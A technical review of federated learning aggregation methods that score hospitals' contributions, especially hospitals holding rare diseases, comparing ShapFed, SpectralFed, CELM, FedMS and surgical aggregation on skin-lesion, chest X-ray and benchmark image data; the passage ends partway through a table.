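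Size also affects the scores indirectly. A large hospital takes more local steps, so its update is longer and pulls the average towards it, which raises the hospital's score whether or not its update is more useful. For example, if two updates are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, their cosines with the equally weighted average are 0.95 and 0.32, and ShapFed-WA would assign them weights of about 60% and 40%.

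### How well the scores track contributions

Tastan and colleagues compared ShapFed's scores with exact Shapley values on a public collection of chest X-rays, 700 showing tuberculosis and 3,500 normal. They divided one class among five clients in shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the other class in the reverse order. The third client, which has 20% of each class, should contribute most, and the two clients with only one class should contribute least. ShapFed's scores matched this expectation, as did the exact values, which were based on accuracy on separate validation images. CGSV, which uses every layer of the network, overestimated the fourth client's contribution.

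Tastan and colleagues report that the five clients had equal amounts of data. With those shares, the clients can be equal only if the two classes have the same number of images, so either tuberculosis was not a minority class in the experiment or the clients differed in size.

A second test used CIFAR-10. One of four clients had all the images of one class, and all four shared the other nine classes equally. The three clients without that class correctly received the lowest scores for it. However, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, so this class was not rare, and the client that had it was also the largest. These results show that the class scores can identify which clients have a class when it is well represented.

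### Results on skin lesions

Tastan and colleagues trained a standard image network on Fed-ISIC2019 for 200 rounds. The table gives the balanced accuracy they report for each centre, in percent, and the means calculated from those figures. The last row gives the correlation they use to measure collaborative fairness.

| | Trained alone | FedAvg | ShapFed-WA | ShapFed, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
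| Barcelona | 67.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 25.7 | 40.9 | 44.3 | 44.4 |
| Vienna, DermLite | 42.3 | 57.2 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
| Queensland | 31.0 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| New York | 18.5 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 40.6 |
| Vienna, Heine | 15.6 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Mean | 33.4 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
| Correlation | | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

ShapFed-WA beats FedAvg at all six centres, by between 3.3 and 7.8 points. Barcelona did better alone than with FedAvg, so it had little reason to take part, but it no longer does better alone when the centres use ShapFed-WA. Collaborative fairness does not improve. Client fairness does not improve either, since the gap between the best and worst centres grows from 24.5 to 25.0 points.

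The FedAvg in this comparison weights every hospital equally, at least according to the formula in the paper. Barcelona therefore has only a sixth of the weight in the baseline, though it has more than half of the training images. Part of ShapFed-WA's advantage may come from giving Barcelona more weight. A comparison with FedAvg weighted by dataset size would have helped to settle this, but Tastan and colleagues do not report one.

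Readers also have to infer what the scores measure. New York has images of only three diagnoses, so a model that called everything a mole would have a balanced accuracy of 33.3% on New York's own test images. The model New York trained alone scored 18.5%, which means the test images almost certainly covered all eight diagnoses and were the same for every centre. A single shared model has only one score on a single test set, so the six different FedAvg scores must belong to versions of the model that the centres had trained further on their own images. This reading fits a footnote in the longer version of the paper by Tastan and colleagues, which describes the client accuracies in one of the plots as taken before aggregation.

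The paper doesn't report results for individual diseases. A rise of 4.5 points in balanced accuracy over eight classes means the eight recalls rose by 36 points in total. One rare disease could account for all of that, or melanoma, moles and basal cell carcinoma could each have gained 12 points while the rare diseases did not change. Balanced accuracy is the right kind of measure here, but it would be the same in both cases.

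An appendix gives the scores $\Gamma_{k,c}$ for each centre and disease, but these are cosines and don't directly measure how many cases a model finds. Barcelona has the highest scores for most diseases. DermLite and Queensland score higher than MoleMax despite having fewer images, and the Heine archive scores higher on average than New York, which has almost twice as many. Tastan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method favours quality over quantity. The range of diagnoses at each centre may be a simpler explanation, since 94% of the MoleMax images are moles, and New York has only three diagnoses while Heine has six.

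### Weaker models for weaker contributors

The personalised version of ShapFed goes a step further and sends each hospital a different model. Hospital $k$ receives a mixture of the shared model $w_s$ and its own model $w_k$:

$$\bar w_k = \gamma_k w_s + (1-\gamma_k)\, w_k.$$

This formula uses $\gamma_k$ before the weights are scaled to sum to one. The hospital with a mean cosine of 0.8 would receive a mixture that is 90% shared model, and the hospital with a mean cosine of 0.2 would receive one that is 60% shared model. In much of the federated learning literature, personalisation means adapting a model to a client's own patients, but Tastan and colleagues describe their personalisation as a form of penalty, intended to deter participants who contribute nothing or send harmful updates.

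On Fed-ISIC2019, the penalty falls on the two smallest centres. New York's balanced accuracy is 40.6%, compared with 51.5% under FedAvg, and the Heine archive's is 53.2%, compared with 56.2%. The correlation rises to 0.84 (the rounded accuracies in the table give 0.81), mainly because New York and Heine lose so much accuracy. Barcelona, the best contributor, also does worse, scoring 0.8 points less than with ShapFed-WA. There is no sign that New York or Heine sent bad data, yet a rule designed for free-riders would leave their patients with a less accurate model.

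The mixing may also harm training, because each hospital now begins its next round from a different model, and McMahan and colleagues found that averaging works well when the models start from the same point. The harm may be small, since the mixtures have much in common, but it could help explain why the personalised version has a lower mean than ShapFed-WA.

In the chest X-ray experiment, personalised ShapFed increased the mean balanced accuracy of the five clients from 54.4% to 58.6% and the correlation from 0.82 to 0.93. The two clients with only one class stayed at exactly 50% under both FedAvg and ShapFed, which is the score of a model that gives every image the same label. If these scores were also measured after local training, that training left one client unable to recognise tuberculosis and the other unable to recognise normal lungs, whatever the shared model could do. These results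 still contribute to a high correlation because both clients also scored 50% alone. A hospital that joined to recognise a disease it never sees would have gained no balanced accuracy.

### Hospitals with a disease of their own

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) call a client that holds most or all of the images of a class a Maverick. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, they argue that even the Shapley value underestimates Mavericks' contributions. A Maverick's update differs from the others, so early in training it tends to increase the average error of the groups it joins. Later its score approaches the average, which they still consider unfair if the Maverick has more data than other clients.

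Their argument is partly heuristic, and they judge fairness by comparing a client's share of the credit with its share of the images. By that standard, a tiny score would be fair for a small specialist hospital. Their experiments also use Mavericks that have much more data than other clients. The objection that matters for rare diseases is that overall accuracy gives little credit for a disease that makes up 1% of the test images, as in the example of P, Q and R.

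ShapFed's cosines have a different problem, which follows from the way absent classes behave in the last layer. Suppose one hospital out of six has a disease, and its training moves the disease's vector by a distance $u$ towards the features of that disease. The other five each move the vector by $d$ away from the features of their own images. As before, let the features have length 1 and the two kinds have an inner product of 0.5. With equal weights and $r = 5d/u$, the cosines with the average are

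$$\text{Maverick: } \frac{1 - r/2}{\sqrt{1 - r + r^2}}, \qquad \text{others: } \frac{r - 1/2}{\sqrt{1 - r + r^2}}.$$

When the five hospitals together push half as hard as the Maverick ($r = 0.5$), the Maverick scores 0.87 and the others score 0. When they push twice as hard ($r = 2$), the scores are reversed, so hospitals that have never seen the disease appear to be its main contributors. By then, the averaged update has also stopped raising the disease's score on true cases. In this simple model, the Maverick therefore scores low for its disease precisely when the shared model is failing to learn it and the Maverick's update matters most.

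In the CIFAR-10 experiment with an exclusive class, the one client that held the class had thousands of images of it and a normal share of the other nine classes. Its update for the exclusive class was therefore strong, and its updates for the other nine agreed with those of the other clients. A hospital that treats one rare disease and little else has neither that many images of its disease nor a normal share of the other classes.

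Fed-ISIC2019 cannot be used to test this case because none of its small centres specialises in rare diseases. Leclercq and colleagues' percentages and image counts imply that Barcelona has about 85% of the actinic keratoses, 68% of the squamous cell carcinomas, 53% of the dermatofibromas and 44% of the vascular lesions. New York and the Heine archive together have about eight images of these four diagnoses. A rule that favours large centres therefore also favours the rare diseases, which might not happen in a federation that included a small referral clinic.

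Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, do more to protect such a clinic. Their method, FedMS, computes an approximate Shapley value for each client and class, using the recall $V_c$ of that class on validation images. Where ShapFed gives every class the same importance, FedMS gives more to classes that the model recognises badly:

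$$\beta_c = \frac{e^{(1-V_c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1-V_j)/T}}.$$

The setting $T$ controls how much more importance goes to classes with low recall. If recall is 90% on one class and 20% on another, the class with 20% recall receives 67% of the importance at $T = 1$ and 97% at $T = 0.2$. The server prefers clients with high scores when it chooses participants for a round.

In their test on handwritten digits, 2 of 50 clients were Mavericks and the server chose a tenth of the clients each round. With FedAvg, accuracy was about the same with or without the Mavericks, which suggests that FedAvg made little use of them. With FedMS, including them raised accuracy. The digits are about equally common, so this tests low label coverage, not a class with few images. FedMS also needs the validation images that ShapFed was designed to avoid.

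Giving a Maverick more influence does not always help. Huang and colleagues found that including one in every round hurt accuracy in the long run. Their selection method, FedEMD, selects Mavericks often at first and less often later. On CIFAR-10, it needed 107 rounds to reach 99% of the accuracy that random selection achieved, compared with 143 for random selection and about 144 for selection by Shapley value. All the hospitals usually take part in every round, so the closest equivalent would be to change their weights during training. ShapFed updates its weights, but it bases them on alignment rather than on which diseases the model still misses.

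### SpectralFed and SpectralFuse

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ShapFed, introduces a successor called SpectralFed. Ukaye and colleagues object that similarity scores can penalise updates that are useful because they are different. SpectralFed measures how widely a client's update spreads over the classes instead of comparing it with the average.

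Let $U_k$ be the matrix of changes that client $k$ makes to the last layer, with one row per class. The eigenvalues of $U_k U_k^{\top}$ give the amount of change along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and the client's score is their entropy:

$$S_k = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j, \qquad a_k = \frac{S_k}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

The entropy is zero if all the change lies along one direction and largest if it is spread evenly across directions. Late in training, the class vectors of many networks become almost perpendicular, so an even spread suggests that the client's data cover many classes. Ukaye and colleagues illustrate this with three clients that have the same number of images of handwritten digits but differ in how many different digits the images show. The clients' entropies correlate positively with the accuracy of the models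 they train alone.

This score is worse than ShapFed's for a hospital with a single disease. If all the hospital's images have nearly the same features, training moves every class vector along the same line, either towards those features or away from them. The update then has only one direction, so the entropy is close to zero and the hospital gets almost no weight.

A less extreme specialist fares little better. Suppose 90% of its change lies along one direction and 10% along another, while each of five general hospitals spreads its change evenly over eight. The entropies are 0.33 and 2.08, and the specialist's weight is 3.0%. With the slightly different formula that the paper gives for its software, the weight would be 1.7%. (Ukaye and colleagues describe the two formulas as equivalent up to a scaling factor, but that factor depends on how evenly the change is spread, so it differs between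 clients.)

Ukaye and colleagues suggest that entropy can reflect the value of clients with minority labels. That may be true for a hospital that sees rare diseases alongside many others, because the score is higher for a broader mix of diseases. The score does not depend on whether any other hospital has the same diseases.

The second method, SpectralFuse, combines the entropy with ShapFed's average cosine. It keeps a running estimate of each client's contribution and updates it every round with both scores, using a Kalman filter, a standard technique for combining noisy measurements. The filter gives more weight to whichever score ranks the clients in an order closer to its current estimate. Ukaye and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards consistency rather than correctness. In one of their runs, the filter came to weight the cosines more heavily, although the entropies were the better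 guide to accuracy. A single-disease hospital would probably score low on both, in which case combining them would not help.

They tested the methods on Fed-ISIC2019 with a larger network, already trained on everyday photographs, for 300 rounds. FedAvg again used equal weights. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| | Balanced accuracy | Correlation of weights with accuracy alone |
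|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 51.3 ± 1.0 | |
| ShapFed | 51.6 ± 1.9 | 0.92 |
| SpectralFed | 55.6 ± 0.7 | 0.82 |
| SpectralFuse | 55.3 ± 0.5 | 0.86 |

The penalties for low contributors were switched off, so the ShapFed row corresponds to ShapFed-WA. Its advantage over equal weights, 4.5 points in the original experiment, is now 0.3 points and well within the noise. The network and training settings differ, and the original scores appear to come from locally trained versions of the model, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But the 2024 table gives no standard deviations, and the newer result is a reason not to rely on it. (The developers of CELM have since tested ShapFed again as well.)

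SpectralFed and SpectralFuse gained about four points over equal weights. Like the ShapFed paper, the paper by Ukaye and colleagues doesn't report recall for individual diseases or compare its results with weighting by size.

This correlation compares the accuracy a client reaches by training alone with its weight, whereas the one in the earlier table compares that accuracy with the quality of the model the client ends up with. Of the three methods, ShapFed has the highest correlation but the least accurate shared model, and SpectralFed has the lowest correlation but the most accurate one. Ukaye and colleagues conclude that good estimates of contribution may not produce a better shared model. They suspect that local training, which their method does not change, is the main limit on the model's accuracy.

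Their most uneven split of CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 and five clients, comes closest to a federation made up of Mavericks. Accuracy on it was 67.1% with equal weights, 66.2% with SpectralFuse, 65.2% with SpectralFed and 58.1% with ShapFed. On CIFAR-100 with the same parameter, ShapFed did better than equal weights, at 36.3% against 33.6%. With a hundred classes split among five clients, each client probably had a fair range of classes and so was less of a specialist.

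## CELM: probing each hospital's model for each disease

ShapFed and SpectralFed can give a hospital little weight because its update is unusual, even when the cause is a disease that the other hospitals never see. CELM (Contribution Estimation from Logit Maximization) is meant to avoid this. The server tests how strongly each hospital's model responds to each disease, compares the hospitals disease by disease, and then averages over diseases. A team that includes the ShapFed and SpectralFed papers' first authors published CELM in May 2026. Like those methods, it needs no validation images, and hospitals do not have to report how many images they have.

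### From probe to weight

A logit is the score that the last layer gives a class. After a round of local training, the server takes a hospital's model and searches for an input image that makes one disease's logit as large as possible. It starts from random noise and leaves the model's parameters $w$ alone. At each step it computes how the logit $s_c$ changes with every pixel of the image $x$ and adjusts the pixels to increase

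$$s_c(x; w) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

where the second term stops the pixel values from growing without limit. After 200 steps it records the logit it has reached, $u_{k,c}$ for hospital $k$ and disease $c$. It runs the same search for every disease on every hospital's model, and on the shared model as well. The images it ends up with are abstract patterns that look nothing like the training data.

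The search should reach a higher logit if the hospital has images of the disease. Training without such images only lowers the disease's score, which harms the shared model but makes absent diseases easier to detect. CELM lets the differences between hospitals build up by keeping their last layers separate at first. During the probing rounds, each hospital receives the shared earlier layers from the server but keeps training its own last layer.

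A suitable pattern can produce a fairly large logit for almost any class, so the server subtracts a baseline $b$, the average of the shared model's logits over all $M$ diseases. What remains is the hospital's evidence for the disease. The server then divides each hospital's evidence by the total for that disease and averages over diseases:

$$q_{k,c} = \max(0,\, u_{k,c} - b), \qquad r_{k,c} = \frac{q_{k,c}}{\sum_j q_{j,c}}, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_{k,c}.$$

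If no hospital has evidence for some disease, the server leaves that disease out and rescales the weights. The server smooths the weights from round to round, starting from equal weights, and freezes them after the first 5% of rounds. From then on, the hospitals share the whole model and the server computes an ordinary weighted average.

Take the three hospitals from the earlier example, with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 images, and suppose the probes give the following evidence:

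| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, common disease | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Evidence, rare disease | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Share of evidence, common disease | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Share of evidence, rare disease | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 22.5% | 27.5% | 50% |

Hospital C benefits because the server divides by the total for each disease. Without that step, adding up each hospital's evidence would give weights of 30%, 33% and 37%.

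CELM's weights would give the rare disease an effective share of 10.4%, compared with 7.2% under equal weights and 1.55% under weights by size. They would also reduce the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 1,800. Because $a_k$ still applies to a whole model, hospital C's parameters for the common disease also get half the weight in the average, although C has the least evidence for that disease.

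### How much weight a specialist gets

The evidence shares for each disease add up to one, so every disease accounts for $1/M$ of the total weight, whether the federation has 200 images of it or 12,000. This favours rare diseases but limits how much weight a specialist hospital can gain. With eight diagnoses, a hospital that has all the evidence for one disease and none for the others gets a weight of 12.5%. If it has 2% of the images, that is much more than the 2% it would get from weighting by size, but in a federation of six hospitals it is less than the 16.7% it would get from equal weights. CELM gives such a hospital more than an equal share only if there are more hospitals than diagnoses.

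The gain also depends on what else the hospital sees. Huang and colleagues use "Maverick" for a client whose images nearly all belong to its special class, while Yang and colleagues use it for a client that has a special class plus an even share of everything else. With ten classes and five clients, CELM would give the first kind of Maverick 10% of the weight and the second kind 28%, if the evidence for each class is split evenly among the clients that have it.

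Huang and colleagues also allow for "shared Mavericks", several clients that share a class no other client has. Two specialist hospitals treating the same disease would split that disease's $1/M$ share of the weight, even if each had only a handful of cases.

### Skin lesions

CELM's developers tested it on Fed-ISIC2019 with its six natural centres and ViT-B/16, a widely used image network. These are the balanced accuracies of the shared model, in percent, with standard deviations over three runs:

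| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 61.25 ± 0.04 |
| CGSV | 26.17 ± 0.59 |
| ShapFed | 62.31 ± 0.16 |
| CFFL | 62.60 ± 6.34 |
| CELM | 70.18 ± 0.58 |

CFFL is an older method that scores clients on validation images. ShapFed beats equal weights by 1.1 points here, compared with 4.5 in its original test and 0.3 in the SpectralFed experiments. CELM's 8.9-point advantage is far larger than the variation between runs.

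It is also far larger than most of CELM's gains on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, CELM beat equal weights by 1.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points, with standard deviations of about one or two points in most cases. Something about the skin-lesion benchmark must suit CELM better.

Barcelona is the obvious candidate. The developers gave every centre the same weight in FedAvg so that neither method would use information reported by the hospitals. As in the ShapFed test, this gives Barcelona much less weight than its share of the images, and CELM probably gives it more than FedAvg does. The class percentages from Leclercq and colleagues allow a rough estimate if we assume, for simplicity, either that a centre's evidence for a disease is proportional to its number of images or that it is the same at every centre with any images of the disease.

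| | Equal weights | Weights by size | CELM, evidence follows image counts | CELM, evidence follows presence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 17% | 53% | 61% | 22% |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 17% | 17% | 9% | 14% |
| Vienna, DermLite | 17% | 14% | 15% | 22% |
| Queensland | 17% | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| New York | 17% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Vienna, Heine | 17% | 2% | 1% | 14% |

These weights were not measured, and smoothing would pull the real ones towards equality. But if evidence is roughly proportional to image counts, CELM's weighting is close to weighting by size. A federation can weight by size without probing if its hospitals report their image counts. The comparison again leaves out FedAvg weighted by size, which might also have gained much of the 8.9 points.

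The effective class shares would change only moderately. Squamous cell carcinoma's share would be 3.1% under the image-count assumption and 2.6% under the presence assumption, compared with 2.0% under equal weights. Dermatofibroma's share would stay at about 1% under both assumptions.

The extra weight for Barcelona could also speed up training. Barcelona takes many more local steps per round than the other centres, so giving it more weight moves the shared model further each round. If every local step moves a client's model equally far, the shared model moves about 2.2 or 1.2 times as far as under equal weights, depending on which of the two estimates is used. A model that was still improving when training stopped would benefit from this, regardless of how the weighting affects rare diseases.

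As with ShapFed, the balanced accuracy does not settle which diseases gained.

### Mavericks on ordinary images

The developers measured accuracy on rare classes separately, but on ordinary pictures rather than medical images. They gave some classes of CIFAR-10 and of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, mainly to Maverick clients.

| | FedAvg, equal weights | CGSV | ShapFed | CFFL | CELM |
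|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rare classes | 39.95 | 0 | 38.16 | 44.69 | 61.21 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | 64.75 | 42.12 | 64.14 | 62.10 | 68.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rare classes | 81.76 | 0 | 82.02 | 82.99 | 90.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, balanced accuracy | 84.79 | 50.74 | 84.87 | 84.39 | 87.32 |

This is good evidence that CELM can find a Maverick and that giving it more weight helps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the rare classes rises by 21 points. Balanced accuracy also rises, so any loss on the common classes was smaller than the gain on the rare ones. ShapFed does no better than equal weights on the rare classes, as expected, because its score averages a client's similarity to the others over all classes. CFFL's 44.69% varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

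Scoring clients by their similarity to the average cannot be the only reason CGSV failed completely, though the developers attribute the failure to it. CGSV still scored 62.7% against 76.8% for FedAvg when every client had nearly the same mix of CIFAR-10 classes and there were no Mavericks to penalise.

A rare class in this experiment is one that few clients have, and the Mavericks have plenty of images of it. The results therefore apply better to a disease concentrated at one large referral centre than to dermatofibroma. When every client had nearly the same class mix, CELM scored 76.2%, slightly below FedAvg but within the noise.

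CELM also seems to help less when there are more classes. On a 47-class dataset of handwritten characters, its advantage over equal weights was at most 0.4 points in four of the five splits and 1.8 points in the other. The developers suggest that noisy evidence matters more with so many classes. Another reason may be that each class accounts for only 2.1% of the weight, so a client that is the only one with a particular class gains little weight from it.

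### Adding a correction to local training

Because CELM changes only what the server does, hospitals can combine it with changes to local training. The developers tried it with restricted softmax, which reduces the effect of local training on classes a client does not have. On a Fashion-MNIST split with strong label skew, CELM alone scored 83.7%, restricted softmax alone 85.4% and the two together 85.8%.

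On the CIFAR-10 Maverick split, adding restricted softmax to CELM lowered accuracy from 68.60% to 63.74%. Restricted softmax alone reached 62.5%, less than ordinary FedAvg, so the correction appears to be harmful in that setting with either set of aggregation weights. It may also interfere with the probes, because CELM finds absent classes partly by how far local training has lowered their logits, and restricted softmax reduces that difference. The CELM paper describes the method as a possible addition to any local training method, but this result means each combination needs to be tested separately.

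They also tried adjusting for unequal numbers of local steps, as Wang, Liu and colleagues had proposed. On the CIFAR-10 Maverick split this gave 64.9%, almost the same as FedAvg, so unequal steps do not seem to explain FedAvg's poor result there.

### Free-riders

A server that gives unusual clients more weight should be able to tell them apart from clients that contribute nothing. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) describes free-riders as participants who benefit from the shared model while contributing data that is poor, redundant or negligible in quantity. CELM's developers simulated the redundant kind. Their free-rider has only a few classes, like a Maverick, but other clients have plenty of images of those classes.

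In one experiment the free-rider was the only unusual client, and in a harder one the federation also contained a Maverick. The developers measured how well each method's scores separated the free-rider from the useful clients using AUROC, the probability that the free-rider scores lower than a randomly chosen useful client. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With a Maverick present on CIFAR-10, CELM's AUROC was 1.00, ShapFed's 0.97, CFFL's 0.67 and CGSV's 0.08. CGSV therefore scored nearly every useful client below the free-rider.

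Even when CELM ranks a free-rider last, the server needs a threshold to separate it from useful clients. The server subtracts the average score from each client's score, divides by the standard deviation and flags every client below the threshold. Averaged over several thresholds, CELM wrongly flagged 11% of useful clients in the harder CIFAR-10 test, compared with 7% for ShapFed. On Fashion-MNIST, CELM did better, wrongly flagging 8% against ShapFed's 23%. A relative threshold also can't establish that a federation has no free-riders, because some hospital always has the lowest score.

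On Fed-ISIC2019, that hospital could easily be New York, which has only three diagnoses, all of which every other centre also has. If evidence depends only on whether a centre has a disease, New York's score is 1.7 standard deviations below the average. But its patients may need the shared model more than most, because its own images cover so few diseases. Using a low CELM score to reduce New York's influence on the averaged model is reasonable, but using it to exclude New York or send it a worse model would repeat the problem with ShapFed's personalised version.

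### Computing cost and calibration

Probing the six centres' models and the shared model for eight diagnoses takes 56 searches, or 11,200 steps, in each round that includes probing. Each step runs one artificial image forwards and backwards through a network. Local training does the same for 18,597 real images when every centre makes one pass through its data, so probing adds roughly 60% to the computation in those rounds. Only 5% of rounds include probing, so it adds about 3% over the whole run. The server runs the searches, and because they are independent, it can run them at the same time if it has enough memory.

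The amount of probing grows with the number of hospitals multiplied by the number of diseases. Large federations or high-resolution images might require probing only a sample, according to the CELM paper. In the paper's experiments, CELM performed well with 100 to 400 search steps. Extending the probing phase from 5% to 30% of the rounds made little difference to accuracy, which rose by 0.8 points on one CIFAR-10 split and fell by 0.7 on another, both within the noise.

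In a run of 200 rounds, the server would probe for only ten. If smoothing kept 90% of the old weights each time, about 35% of the final weights would still come from the equal weights at the start. CELM then freezes the weights, so it cannot respond if a hospital begins to see a new disease later or if the shared model still misses a disease near the end of training.

The more serious weakness, which the developers acknowledge, is that the evidence depends on how well calibrated the hospitals' models are, or how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. If the baseline in the three-hospital example is 5, hospital A's raw logits are 14 for the common disease and 5 for the rare one. Doubling all of A's logits would make its model more confident without changing its predictions. But A's evidence would rise from 9 to 23 for the common disease and from 0 to 5 for the rare one. Its weight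 would rise from 22.5% to 50%, and hospital C's would fall from 50% to 33%.

Logits tend to grow as a network keeps training on the same images, so this may happen without deliberate manipulation. A large hospital takes more steps in each round, and its last layer never returns to the shared average during the probing phase. High logits could reflect long training as well as knowledge of a disease. Still, on Fed-ISIC2019 the evidence matched the centres' true class mixes closely enough to raise a privacy question.

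### Maverick-aware Shapley valuation

A server with labelled validation images can measure recall directly instead of inferring it from logits. Yang and colleagues do this in FedMS, the client-selection method with the class importances $\beta_c$ described earlier. For each class $c$, the server estimates a Shapley value $\phi_{i,c}$ for client $i$, measuring the performance of a group of clients by recall on that class. It smooths these values over rounds and scores the client by their weighted sum, $\sum_c \beta_c\,\phi_{i,c}$.

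*Rewarding the Rare* (Yang, Buyukates and Markopoulou, 2025), the later version of the work, describes the method as reweighting the validation scores by class. Because Shapley values are linear, weighting the class recalls before computing the values gives the same result as computing a value for each class and then weighting those. This holds as long as the class importances are the same for every group of clients.

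CELM gives each disease the same importance throughout, whereas FedMS changes the importance as the model learns. With eight diagnoses and $T = 1$, a disease that the model never recognises would have an importance of 28% if the model always recognised the other seven. This would fall to 12.5% once the model always recognised that disease too. A specialist's score therefore falls as the model learns to recognise the specialist's disease.

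The server chooses each client for the next round with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the client's score. A Shapley value based on recall cannot exceed 1, so a client with the maximum score is only about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of zero.

The FedMS server then searches for the group of participants whose averaged model has the highest total recall over the classes, a step that may matter more than the previous choice. It averages only that group's models, weighting them by size, and discards the rest for that round. Maximising total recall is the same as maximising balanced accuracy on the validation images, so this step directly promotes class fairness. It would also work in a federation where every hospital takes part in every round. However, if there are only a few validation images of a rare disease, the results on one or two of them could determine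 which hospitals the server leaves out.

Yang and colleagues ran the 50-client test described earlier on CIFAR-10 as well as on handwritten digits. Each of the two Mavericks was the only owner of one class. These are the overall accuracies with the main Shapley approximation, in percent:

| | Random selection (FedAvg) | FedEMD | FedMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.8 ± 0.1 | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 82.9 ± 0.5 |
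| CIFAR-10 | 60.9 ± 0.1 | 62.7 ± 0.1 | 64.8 ± 0.5 |

The reported results do not include accuracies for the Mavericks' own classes. But a model that missed both of those classes could score only about 80% on the digits, so FedMS must have learned to recognise at least some of their images. The CIFAR-10 figures do not allow the same inference. Two other ways of approximating the Shapley values gave similar gains.

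These tests are weaker evidence about hospitals than they might seem, because hospitals usually take part in every round. Random selection includes a given Maverick in only a tenth of the rounds, so a method can gain a lot just by choosing it more often. Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which all five clients took part, including one Maverick. Ordinary Shapley values gave the Maverick a considerably smaller reward than the other clients, and the class importances increased its reward relative to theirs. This improves collaborative fairness but does not necessarily make the shared model better at recognising the Maverick's class.

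The 2024 paper leaves open whether an attacker could pose as a Maverick to gain influence. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues added experiments with adversaries and free-riders, and report that FedMS still improved the model and recognised valuable clients better. These experiments again used standard benchmark datasets.

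## Surgical aggregation: averaging a chest X-ray model class by class

ShapFed and CELM both score hospitals disease by disease, then reduce the scores to one weight for each hospital's whole model. The server could instead keep the diseases separate, because a classifier's last layer has its own parameters for each disease. *Surgical Aggregation* (Kulkarni, Kanhere and colleagues, 2023) does this for chest X-rays. Its purpose is to combine hospitals that annotate different findings, not to help rare diseases, but it also stops hospitals that haven't labelled a disease from diluting the parameters learned by the only one that has.

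### When a missing label is not a negative

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so each finding needs its own yes-or-no label. Two large public collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and Stanford's CheXpert, cover 14 and 13 findings but share only seven. An NIH image therefore has no label for six of CheXpert's findings, and the patient may have any of them. Fed-ISIC2019 doesn't have this problem because each photograph has exactly one diagnosis, so the label "mole" rules out the other seven diagnoses.

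The easiest way to train on such data is to count every missing label as a negative. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FedMLP*, tested this on eight NIH findings and eight clients. When each client left one finding unlabelled, FedAvg had a balanced accuracy of 63.3%. When each client labelled only one finding, it scored 50.0%, the same as a model that calls every image negative. (For yes-or-no findings, balanced accuracy is the mean of the recall on images with the finding and the recall on images without it, averaged over findings.)

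If only one of eight equally large clients labels a finding, an image that clearly shows it has just a one-in-eight chance of a positive label. A model that fits these labels gives such an image a probability of at most 12.5%, far below the usual threshold of 50%. It may still rank images sensibly. Its AUROC, the probability that an image with the finding scores higher than one without it, was 66.6%.

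A partial loss skips missing labels, so each client trains only on the findings it annotates. In the same test, this raised balanced accuracy to just 53.3%, and AUROC fell slightly. Removing the false negatives is not enough if the server still averages the whole model.

### One round with two hospitals

Kulkarni and colleagues merge the feature layers, which compute an image's features $h$, separately from the last layer. The last layer gives each finding $c$ its own probability, $\sigma(v_c \cdot h + b_c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike in a softmax, raising the probability of one finding does not lower the others.

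In their example, one hospital (call it D) annotates pneumonia and cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Hospital E annotates pneumonia and effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. A round then goes like this:

1. Both hospitals start with the same feature layers. D has outputs for pneumonia and cardiomegaly, and E has outputs for pneumonia and effusion.
2. Each hospital trains its model on its own labels.
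3. The server averages the feature layers of the two models in the ordinary way.
4. The server averages the two pneumonia outputs, and copies D's cardiomegaly output and E's effusion output unchanged.

The shared model now has three outputs, though neither hospital annotates all three findings or needs to know what the other annotates. In general, if $S_c$ is the set of hospitals that annotate finding $c$, the rule for its vector is

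$$v_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{k \in S_c} v_c^k,$$

and the same rule applies to $b_c$.

Surgical aggregation keeps all of D's update to the cardiomegaly output in that round. Ordinary averaging with a partial loss would keep only half of it, because E would return that output unchanged. With ten hospitals, it would keep a tenth.

The feature layers also need care, because many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by their mean and spread, and both differ between hospitals' scans. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification on Distributed Non-iid Datasets* (2023), the same group froze those layers at the values from earlier training on everyday photographs and averaged the rest. Surgical aggregation uses this method.

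### One weight per hospital or one per disease

Suppose D and E both annotate cardiomegaly and effusion, but D has most of the cardiomegaly cases and E most of the effusions. Local training at D raises the cardiomegaly score on a typical case by 4 and lowers the effusion score by 2, while training at E lowers the cardiomegaly score by 2 and raises the effusion score by 4. If the features stay fixed and D has weight $a$, averaging changes the cardiomegaly score by $6a - 2$ and the effusion score by $4 - 6a$.

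| | Cardiomegaly | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +1 | +1 |
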